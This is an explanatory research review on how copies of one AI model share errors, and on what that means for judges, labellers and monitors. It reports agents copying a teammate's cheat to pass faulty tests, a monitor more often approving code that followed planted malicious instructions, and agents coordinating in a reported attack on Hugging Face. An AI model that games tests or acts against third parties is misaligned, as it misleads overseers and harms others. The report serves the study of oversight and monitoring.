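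Agents seem to follow a cheat both because the file makes it look permitted and because the code shows how to do it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating by Luna fell from 96% to 68%. The code was unchanged, so the label must have made a difference. But 68% is still high, and 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats. The teammate's code showed how to pass a faulty test that no correct program could pass.

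Whether an agent follows a cheat also depends on its model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Nearly all copies of Luna react to a cheat in the same way, so it can spread through a group of them, whereas a group of Opus copies would probably stop it at once. Other models also copied the planted cheats, so an agent can follow a cheat without sharing the cheater's weights. Vaid didn't test whether agents follow their own copies more readily than they follow other models.

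Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 Luna agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Over three more rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30%. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Within the same conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

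Honest agents could sometimes stop the spread of cheating by speaking up. In the networks, their warnings about the faulty test held cheating to 12%, compared with 30% without them. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the earlier cheat carried no label, but 82% cheated after the same warning if the file showed the earlier cheat as accepted.

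## What happens when models check other models with the same training?

Many systems use one model to check another's output. A judge grades or compares outputs, for example to rank chatbots. A labeller marks answers as good or bad, and another model then trains on those marks. A monitor watches an agent's actions and flags harmful or dishonest ones. In all three roles, the checker is useful only when it catches mistakes the other model made, so shared errors matter more than average accuracy suggests.

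### Two checkers and one fault

Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of all faults. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, so that each checker's score has mean m and variance m × (1 − m). The correlation r between the scores is their covariance divided by this variance, and the covariance is the chance that both miss minus m². Rearranging gives

**chance that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

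If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss 1% of faults when r = 0 and 5.5% when r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, the second checker catches 45% of the faults the first missed, compared with 90% if their misses were independent. In general, if each checker has miss rate m, the second misses a fault that the first missed with probability m + r × (1 − m), which is 55% when m = 10% and r = 0.5.

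In the Amazon study, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between copies with different prompts and 0.34 between different models. If misses were correlated to the same degree, two copies that each miss 10% of faults would both miss 5.8% of them. Two different models with the same miss rate would both miss 4.1%, which is lower but still well above the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

### When the checker shares the author's blind spot

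A model usually fixes the faults it detects while writing an answer, so the faults that remain are mostly ones it tends to miss. A copy that checks the answer may therefore miss a much larger share of these faults than of faults in general.

For example, suppose a model's code contains 100 faults, of which 60 are slips and 40 come from a misconception. A copy of the model catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the other faults, so it misses 42 in total. A different model catches 80% of the slips and 70% of the other faults, so it misses 24. If a developer tested the two checkers only on planted slips, the copy would look better, because it would miss 10% of them while the different model would miss 20%.

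Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family and answers from models in other families. The measure of success, *verifier gain*, is the change in accuracy when a system keeps drawing answers from a model until the checker accepts one, instead of taking the first answer. If a model is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain shrinks to 3 points.

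Models gained least from checking themselves and most from checking models from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Among pairs from different families, the checker accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

Part of the difference in gains could arise because a strong model's own solutions leave little room for improvement, whereas the other families include weaker models, whose solutions leave more. Some models also check their work unprompted. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When Qwen3 or DeepSeek is asked to check its own solutions, it therefore partly repeats a check it has already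 done.

How much checking helps also depends on the task. Checking helped most in logic and mathematics, and a proposed Sudoku solution, for example, is much easier to check than to find. Checking a recalled fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so a copy of a model that has the fact wrong can do little to catch the error.

### A measure of how alike two models are

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how a checker's similarity to the model it checks affects judging and labelling. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reflect accuracy. Two models with unrelated errors are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, but on only 50% if each is right half the time.

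An older measure, error consistency, already corrects for this, but it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), counts them as disagreement and also uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Let a and b be the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. Independent models would both choose it with probability a × b. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, they would agree on a wrong one with probability (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1). The chance agreement is the sum of these two probabilities.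 With four options and a = b = 0.7, it is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative value means they agree less.

CAPA has two weaknesses. It assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, so its baseline for chance agreement is too low, as it was in Kim and colleagues' comparison. It also depends on how confident the models are. Two identical models have a CAPA of 1 if they are always certain, but 0 if they always assign 50% probability to the right option and divide the rest evenly among the others.

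### Judges favour models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues had 39 models write free-form answers to 8,707 questions, and 9 judges marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which the researchers used to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and it stayed between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

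A judge can give higher marks to models that resemble it even without a preference for familiar models. Suppose a judge works out its own answer to each question and accepts every response that matches it. A model's mark is then how often it agrees with the judge, so a model that makes the same mistakes as the judge gets a higher mark. This affects a ranking in the same way as a preference would. Some leaderboards exclude the judge from the models they rank, but models that resemble the judge still have an advantage. A panel of judges removes this advantage only to the extent that its members make different errors, and Kohli's nine judges often made the same ones.

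### Do judges prefer their own outputs?

A judge that usually votes for its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments, used as a proxy for the answers' real quality, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still isn't enough. A judge that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and so pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning against another model's right answer, and gave other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same chance.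 Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Some models still seem to have a real bias. Among the Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, this bias grew steadily with model size, though the figure for the largest model is based on only 50 questions.

The other 90% still matters when the judge's job is to catch mistakes, because a wrong answer gets through whether the judge favours its own work or can't tell that the answer is wrong. The control also removes the effect of shared misconceptions, since a judge will vote equally often for its own wrong answer and for another model's identical one. So a judge with no self-preference can still miss the mistakes that come from its training.

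In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the judges' apparent preference for their own selections likewise disappeared when the analysis adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that inflated their ratings. An analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference overall, but the judges varied a lot.

There is better evidence that judges prefer answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families choose between answers from those families, but never gave a judge its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46% on average. The other three judges also liked Qwen's answers and gave them 54.4%, so only 7.6 points of the 16-point gap are due to the judge. The Yi judge showed the same 7.6-point preference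 for its own family: it gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. The Yi judge's choices alone would not have revealed this, because it supported Yi's answers about as much as the other families' answers.

Measured this way, all four families had a bias of between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Controlling for people's verdicts on 248 of the comparisons didn't reduce it. Much of the bias may come from familiarity. Judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable, fragment by fragment, and allowing for predictability reduced the bias by 61%. The order of the answers was a bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases.

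### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

A model trained on another model's labels can learn the labeller's mistakes. Even so, a stronger model often outperforms the weaker model whose labels it was trained on, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalization*. Goel and colleagues examined how this effect depends on the similarity between labeller and student, using four small models as labellers and three larger ones as students on 15 language tasks.

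| | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Small labeller, already trained on the task | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the labeller's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything the labeller knew | 89.2% |

Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the labeller's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between labeller and student. The labels can correct the student on items that only the student gets wrong, and the student's existing knowledge can outweigh the labeller's mistakes on others, but when both get an item wrong, the label confirms the student's mistake.

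To separate these two effects, Goel and colleagues compared the student with a version of the same model trained on correct labels. The student was right on 71.9% of the items that this version got right and the labeller got wrong, so it had often not picked up the labeller's errors. It was also right on 42.2% of the items that the labeller got right and this version got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the labeller, but some of it could be chance, since two training runs of one model will differ on borderline items whatever the labels.

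These results are a reason not to use a closely related model as the labeller, even an accurate one. Subliminal learning is another reason, because preferences unrelated to the labels pass most easily between models with the same base model.

### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Less similar checkers may be better, but they could become harder to find as models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to measure each model's average similarity to models from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Switching to a different network design, Mamba, might not be enough to make models more diverse.

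Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but the two studies overlap because both used MMLU-Pro answers from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Errors in the answer key could explain only a little of the trend. If 3% of the keys on a ten-option test were wrong, two models that knew 70% of the answers and otherwise erred independently would have a CAPA of about 0.05. Rising confidence could also increase CAPA, but Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures of similarity.

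They conclude that developers may come to rely more on AI checkers just as those checkers become more likely to share the errors they are supposed to find. They also note that their results on judging and labelling are correlations. To show that similarity itself causes the harm, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Their measure also needs multiple-choice answers, so it can't yet show whether models write the same faulty code or approve the same harmful actions.

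### Monitoring an agent's actions

How an action is presented to a monitor can matter as much as the model's weights. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. The models rated an action more favorably when it appeared in their own earlier output than when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

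In one test, models rated whether their own code worked. When they did this in a new conversation, they rated a working program above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated the code in the same response they wrote it in. In another test, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

Just telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was also much weaker when another model or a person had produced the action, even if the action appeared in the monitor's own output. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of actions produced by others may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own actions.

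A copy in a new conversation avoids most of this bias but keeps any blind spot stored in its weights. A model may also be a poor monitor for behaviour it is prone to itself. In Vaid's experiments, most copies of GPT-5.6 Luna imitated an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test. However, a model may well recognise a cheat that it would commit itself.

Blind spots are more serious when many agents act together. If a monitor misses each harmful action independently 10% of the time, it will soon catch at least one of hundreds of agents. If it misses a whole type of action, every agent taking that action can escape notice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Some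 risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that most of the activity came from one internal model and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had a common goal and could talk to each other, so the case doesn't show whether having the same weights made them cooperate more readily. METR had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read much of the material in over a thousand long transcripts.

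### What a copy can still catch

A copy may understand the model it checks better than an unrelated model would. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps others predict how it will answer other questions. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped more in every family of models, including one whose models don't reason in writing before they answer. A model therefore seems to have some knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks, and a copy may share that knowledge because it has the same weights. That might help it notice when an agent behaves out of character. But a copy with the same misconception as the agent could predict the agent's mistake perfectly and still approve it.

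A copy can also do well simply because it has a different task. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 116 programming problems and had each model review and rewrite its own drafts and the other's, without running the code. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of the problems alone and 84.5% when a copy reviewed its drafts. The copy fixed 21 of the 33 failed drafts and broke 6 of the 83 that worked. GPT-5.5 must therefore have been able to see most of its faults on a second look. Claude's drafts started at 91.4%, and review by a copy left the score unchanged, fixing three drafts and breaking three.

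Extra evidence can help even when the model can't find its own mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agents completed 51% of the chains. The tests they wrote barely reduced the chance of a mistake, presumably because an agent that misunderstands a request writes tests with the same misunderstanding. When models reviewed finished code, they were right about whether it worked only 53% of the time.

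But telling the agents only that hidden tests had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the code, raised completion to 59%. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes after this message, and between a quarter and a half when it named the failing test. So the model could correct some of its own mistakes once it had evidence that they existed. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke at some stage, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

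A test result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how any model reads the code. A checker from another company may still make many of the same mistakes. On the first attempt, all ten models in Cuadron and Gupta's study failed the same 16% of the 280 chains, or about 45. If the models had failed independently, the expected number would have been less than one. Some chains may be harder than others, but the models often fail together whatever the cause.

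### When is a less similar checker worth a loss of accuracy?

A different model can also be a worse checker. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the share that worked fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it fixed three drafts and broke thirteen. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, the share rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, a bigger improvement than a copy of GPT-5.5 made. But Claude alone scored 91.4%, at about half the cost of having GPT-5.5 write and Claude review. The results of Xiang and colleagues therefore seem to come more from Claude's ability than from the difference between the models.

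Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found some evidence that adding a different model as a reviewer catches more errors than adding another copy. The test used 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by copies in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by a copy and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Both copies caught 52% of the errors that either one found, compared with 41% for the mixed pair. However, the mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than a copy. Song also couldn't confirm that the records of the copies' reviews were unedited. Since the errors were planted, the test probably understates how much a copy would miss in its own model's work.

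The value of the trade depends on whether the outside model replaces the copy or joins it. If there is only one checker, its value depends on how many of the author model's actual faults it misses. Its similarity to the author model matters only insofar as it affects that number.

If the outside model joins an existing checker, it can be much less accurate and still be the better choice. For checkers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the joint-miss formula becomes

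m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

Suppose the first checker misses 10% of faults. If we add a copy that also misses 10%, and the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%. The table shows the highest miss rate an outside model could have and still bring the pair's miss rate down to 5.5%.

| Correlation with the first checker | Highest miss rate that does as well as the copy |
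| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0 | 55% |

With the two correlations from the Amazon study, the outside model could miss about 18% of faults and still be as good a second checker as the copy. A model that missed half would almost certainly be worse, because no two capable models in these studies made errors that were close to independent.

Two less similar checkers catch more faults, but they also raise more false alarms, which reduces their advantage. Suppose each checker wrongly objects to 5% of sound work, and an objection from either is enough to stop it. Two checkers whose false alarms have a correlation of 0.5 stop 7.4% of sound work, while two independent ones stop 9.8%. If the checker rewrites the work instead of flagging it, as in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, false alarms can turn into new faults. Better drafts contain more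 sound work to spoil, so an outside reviewer that improves a weak model's drafts can make a strong model's worse.

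## Which designs help copies pool evidence or make shared errors rarer?

A second checker can catch some shared mistakes after a group has made them. Builders can also change the group itself so that its members share more evidence or misread less of it, depending on which problem the group has.

The simplest way to get agents to share their evidence is to have the software attach everything each agent has to its first message. With this change, both models tested on HiddenBench scored above 90%. It works when the evidence is short and can be shared freely. Other designs need rules for who speaks, what they should contribute and how much weight the others should give it.

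### Steering the discussion

*Consilience* describes a system of the same name that manages a hidden-profile discussion one message at a time. Before each message, every agent reports a probability for each option, and the system averages these reports. It then computes six numbers: how uncertain the average is, how much the agents disagree, how much the latest message repeated earlier ones, how much new evidence it added, how long the transcript is, and whether the group is agreeing too early. The sixth number is above zero only if the average gives one option more than 70% early in the discussion and the latest message added little evidence. The system scores the current state of the discussion with a weighted sum of the six numbers, where lower is better.

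A controller then has an agent challenge the leading option, explain why its view differs, share a new fact, or contribute evidence after a long silence. The simplest controller follows fixed rules, such as asking for a challenge when the group is confident but recent evidence is weak. A separate rule assigns challenges and explanations to the agent whose probabilities are furthest from the average, and requests for evidence to the agent that has spoken least. At the end, the agents vote.

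The system also checks the controller's choice by trying every intervention from the same point in the discussion, letting the agents update their probabilities each time, and comparing the resulting scores. The *regret* of the controller's choice is how much worse its score is than the best one. If the regret exceeds a threshold, the system uses the best-scoring intervention instead. The threshold for each round is calculated from practice discussions. With 19 practice discussions and a target of 90%, it is the 18th smallest of their regrets. The regret in a new discussion will then be within the threshold at least 90% of the time, provided the new discussion resembles the practice ones.

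This guarantee covers only the communication step. A group could take the best available step in every round and still choose the wrong option, because the score measures things like confidence and repetition rather than correctness. The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so if ten rounds each had an independent 90% chance of staying within the threshold, all ten would do so only about 35% of the time.

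The check also adds little, because the system has to try every intervention to calculate the regret. By then it has already found the one that scored best and could simply use it. Across the same 12 models, the rule-based controller averaged 83% with the check and 82% without it.

The table shows accuracy on HiddenBench for some of these models. In round-robin discussion, agents speak in a fixed order. Agents with all the facts answered without discussion.

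| | Round-robin | All the facts | Rule-based controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.5% | 35.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.7% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4% | 61.0% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-24B | 46.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average of 12 models | 26% | 70% | 83% |

For 11 of the 12 models, the controlled groups beat agents that had all the facts. Most of that lead comes from small models, which may benefit from taking the facts one at a time and answering repeatedly. A fairer comparison would be with one agent that has all the facts and uses as much computation as the group.

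The comparison with round-robin discussion is also confounded by differences in the prompts. The controlled agents' prompts list private facts separately and ask for relevant evidence, whereas the original HiddenBench prompts don't mark any fact as private. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything had already doubled their score. The system's finer decisions seem to matter less. Removing any one intervention lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points on average, and letting agents speak in a fixed order produced steps almost as good as those produced by the speaker rule. Most of the gain probably comes from repeatedly asking agents for facts that nobody has mentioned.

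In a rough test, mixing different models gave no sign of better pooling. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Mistral-24B each ran as a group of four copies. A mixed group had one copy of each and ran in four arrangements, which varied which model held which facts. With the rule-based controller, the uniform groups averaged 93.5% on 58 tasks and the mixed ones 91.4%, a difference of about one task. Scores this high leave little room for mixing to show a benefit. Including weak members did lower the score, to 75.9% for a group of Qwen3-32B and three much smaller Qwen models.

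### Dividing the documents on purpose

A builder with all the documents can still divide them among agents, as InfoDelphi does for forecasting. It gives half of the documents to all three of its agents and splits the other half among them. Each agent writes a forecast and an argument that cites documents. InfoDelphi then shares the arguments, but not the forecasts, with the other agents, along with the full text of the cited documents. The agents forecast again, and InfoDelphi averages the new forecasts.

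One question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" during a live television show. Two agents relied on an interview in which she had used the word, and forecast 68% and 72%. The third forecast 22%, because any particular word is unlikely to come up in one short appearance. After the agents exchanged arguments, all three forecasts were between 23% and 28%. She didn't say the word. In an ordinary debate, where every agent read every document and saw the others' forecasts, the group settled on 68%.

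Li and colleagues tested the design on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from the FutureX benchmark. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) before any correction for bias.

| | Polymarket | FutureX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divided documents, arguments only | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| All documents to everyone, arguments only | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| All documents to everyone, arguments and forecasts | 0.182 | 0.243 |
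| Same forecast every time, equal to the share of yes outcomes | 0.178 | 0.229 |

Li and colleagues credit mainly the division of documents, but the results differ between the two sets of questions. On Polymarket, hiding the forecasts accounts for the whole improvement and dividing the documents adds nothing. On FutureX, the reverse is true. Within the divided design, exchanging only numbers, skipping the exchange or dividing the documents at random made the scores slightly worse, but none of these changes was statistically significant. When ordinary debate was also corrected for overestimating the probability of yes, InfoDelphi's remaining lead was small enough to be due to chance on both sets.

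The theory doesn't clearly favour dividing the documents either. Li and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each document adds an independent error and an agent averages over everything it reads. In this case, the divided group is more accurate than a group whose members all read the same two-thirds of the documents. But the same assumptions imply that it is less accurate than a single agent that reads all of them. The variance of the group's error is 25% higher than the single agent's, because the group's average gives the half of the documents that every member reads three times as much weight as the other half. So if one copy can read everything, dividing the documents helps only when the full set misleads copies, for example because they all fixate on the same vivid interview.

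Dividing documents among agents also can't supply information that none of the documents contains. When InfoDelphi forecast whether a football player would change teams, no document mentioned a possible trade. The agents agreed on a probability of 12–14%, but the trade went ahead.

### Wagers that find the informed copy

If only one copy has useful evidence, an equal average drowns it out. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* proposes that each agent submit a forecast and a wager, and that the group use the wagers as weights. Once the outcome is known, an agent that wagered w receives

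w × (its score − the others' average score) − c × w²

The constant c sets the penalty for large wagers. An agent expected to beat the others by A earns the most on average by wagering A / (2c), and an agent expected to do no better than the others should wager nothing. A small neural network sets each wager from the language model's internal activity and learns from past payouts.

In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, and one copy, chosen at random, received the relevant abstract. Averaging the copies' answers with equal weight gave the right answer on 67% of the questions, while two versions of the wagering scheme were right on 86% and 87%. A copy that always had the abstract would have been right on 88%. After training, a copy's wager reflected whether it had received the abstract.

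Weighting agents by their confidence can fail when evidence makes the correct forecast less certain, as it often did in a forecasting test with four copies. The average distance from the correct probabilities was 44 points with confidence weights, 33 with equal weights and 9 with wagers. With twelve copies, eleven of which had no evidence, the distance with wagers grew to 24 points.

In these tests, the group has to find the one informed copy rather than combine several pieces of evidence, which a weighted average can't do well. In the first section's debt example, all four copies report 27%, so their weighted average is 27% whatever they wager, while the correct answer is 88%. An operator who hands out the documents also already knows which copy has one. Wagering is more useful when agents search for themselves and the operator can't tell which found something relevant.

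### Who should hear whom

A network determines whose messages each agent reads. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, a source's score for a reader is the reader's exposure to the source multiplied by how central the source is in the network. The reader's attention to the source is proportional to this score raised to the power 1/β. Scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give attention shares of 50%, 30% and 20% when β = 1, but 81%, 15% and 4% when β = 0.3. In the experiments, the software showed each reader only the sources that made up 90% of its attention, so with β = 0.3 the reader would not see the third source.

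If attention is narrow enough and one pair of agents dominates, the group has at most eight agents' worth of independent information, however large it is. If attention is very wide and every link runs both ways, the number is

(sum of d)² / (sum of d²)

where d is how many others an agent reads. For 24 agents who all read equally many others, this is 24. If 23 of them exchange messages only with the 24th, it is 3.8.

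The main experiment put 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on HiddenBench tasks, with a confident agent in the central position arguing for a wrong answer. Widening attention raised accuracy by 64 points. With narrow attention, a rule that gradually made the most-read sources less visible raised accuracy from 10% to 61% over the discussion. There was no collapse without the planted agent, so the experiment shows how much damage such an agent can do but doesn't measure how often one would arise among copies.

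Equal influence is best only when everyone's evidence is equally good. In a task where agents had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours', groups of strong and weak models had fewer conflicts when the strong models were at the centre. Copies are equally able, so a builder has less reason to put one of them at the centre. A central copy might also have too much data to process, which may be why the collectors in Silo-Bench failed.

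### Correcting a shared misreading

None of these designs changes how a copy interprets what it reads. If a misreading has a consistent direction, the easiest remedy is to measure it on cases with known outcomes and subtract it. In the first section's example, this would raise the accuracy of a hundred copies from 16% to 98%. Li and colleagues' correction towards 30% improved all nine other methods they tested, on both sets of questions, even though they had chosen its figures using only the Polymarket set. Their prompt already warned agents that questions of this kind tend to resolve no, but the forecasts still leaned towards yes.

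Prompts can help when models misunderstand what answer is required. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on an answer marked wrong on 6 of 198 problems, and 4 of those were actual errors. In one, all four gave an energy per mole, but the answer key gave it per gram. Stating the unit in the prompt would probably fix that, but adding a fifth model with the same habit would not. Personas are a weaker remedy, because in the agent-scaling study they changed what agents wrote more than which questions they got right.

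A different base model has different gaps in knowledge, but it has to be accurate enough to help. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but if 15 models guessed at random on a four-option test, at least one would be right on 98.7%. The 98.4% is therefore weak evidence that the group as a whole knows the answers, although Manrique and colleagues take it as a sign of this. They recommend better models, or giving a model the relevant sources, instead of voting.

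Outside tools and data can help even a uniform group, since their results don't depend on the model's weights. A calculator doesn't repeat the model's arithmetic mistakes, and a copy that misremembers a law can read the text. The coding agents in the previous section fixed some of their own mistakes once they learned that a hidden test had failed. However, a copy still decides what to look up and how to interpret the result, so it can keep a misconception even after a search. An external verifier helps only to the extent that it catches the mistakes this particular model makes.

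### Why better vote weights recover little

It might seem that a group could reduce shared errors by giving some votes more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for voters who err independently. On a question with K options, a voter who is right with probability x should get the weight

ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

With two options, a voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the more accurate voter outvotes five of the less accurate ones. Copies with the same prompt are equally accurate, so they all get the same weight, and the best rule is an ordinary majority vote.

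Ai and colleagues weighted the answers of four different models, estimating the weights from patterns of agreement. This raised accuracy on MMLU from 89.3% to 90.4%, still below the best single model's 91.0%. On questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, the weights raised accuracy from 17% to 25%. If all four models choose the same wrong option, no set of positive weights can produce a different answer.

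The same applies to forecasts. If one model forecasts 10 points too high and another 20 points too high, doubling the first forecast and subtracting the second cancels the error. Some of the weights that Douven learned from past questions are negative, which lets even weak models contribute in this way. Copies are wrong by the same amount, so if each forecasts 10 points too high, any average of them is also 10 points too high.

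Adding voters doesn't eliminate shared errors either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives how often a majority vote would be wrong with an unlimited number of equally accurate voters. It assumes that each voter errs when its own hidden score passes a threshold, and that any two voters' scores have correlation ρ. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong on 5% of questions when ρ = 0.1, on 20% when ρ = 0.4, and on 30% when ρ = 1, the same as a single voter.

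### More copies, a second model or new evidence?

Suppose an operator runs model A twelve times on each yes/no question, takes a majority vote, and can double the budget. As in an earlier example, A is right in 90% of its runs on the 70% of questions that are easy for it, and in 20% of its runs on the rest.

The operator could buy twelve more runs of A, or twelve runs of model B. Suppose B is as accurate as A, and four-fifths of the questions that are hard for A are also hard for B. The correlation between one run of A and one of B is then 0.34, the same as between different models in the Amazon study. On questions that are hard for only one of the two models, the combined vote is right 75% of the time. If B were cheaper and weaker, half of all questions might be hard for it, including nine-tenths of those that are hard for A.

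The money could also pay for a search. Suppose the search finds the missing document for a third of A's hard questions, and A then answers those as accurately as the easy ones.

| Use of the budget | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 12 runs of A | 70.3% |
| 24 runs of A | 70.0% |
| 12 runs of A and 12 of an equally good B | 73.0% |
| 12 runs of A and 12 of a weaker B | 66.5% |
| 12 runs of A and a search | 80.2% |

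More copies make the result slightly worse, because they remove majorities that are right by luck on hard questions. The equally good model raises the result by about three points, and the weaker one lowers it by about four. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations with 24 votes. Splitting the votes evenly between two models gained up to about eight points over giving them all to the first model, but lost 5.5 points when the second model had too little knowledge.

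The search does best by a wide margin under these assumptions, and it would match the equally good model even if it fixed only about one hard question in eleven. But it helps only with questions that are hard because A lacks information. If A has the right document but misreads it, finding the document again doesn't help, and a second model or a measured correction is the better choice.

### When to use copies, and what to measure first

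Copies are the sensible choice when length, confidentiality or lack of time rules out giving all the evidence to one copy, as long as each copy can read its own share correctly. They also work well when a reliable test can pick the right answer out of many attempts, or when one model is so much better than the others that working with them would make its answers worse. A second copy that rereads the same evidence does little more than catch random errors.

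Before choosing a design, a builder should test one copy on questions with known answers, giving it all the evidence and as much computation as the group would use. If that copy does badly, better discussion won't be enough. If it succeeds where the group fails, the builder can check the transcripts to see whether private facts never came up or whether agents ignored them. If the facts never came up, the builder can have agents request unshared facts or make disclosure automatic. If agents ignored them, a secretary or a single copy that reads the combined evidence may be enough.

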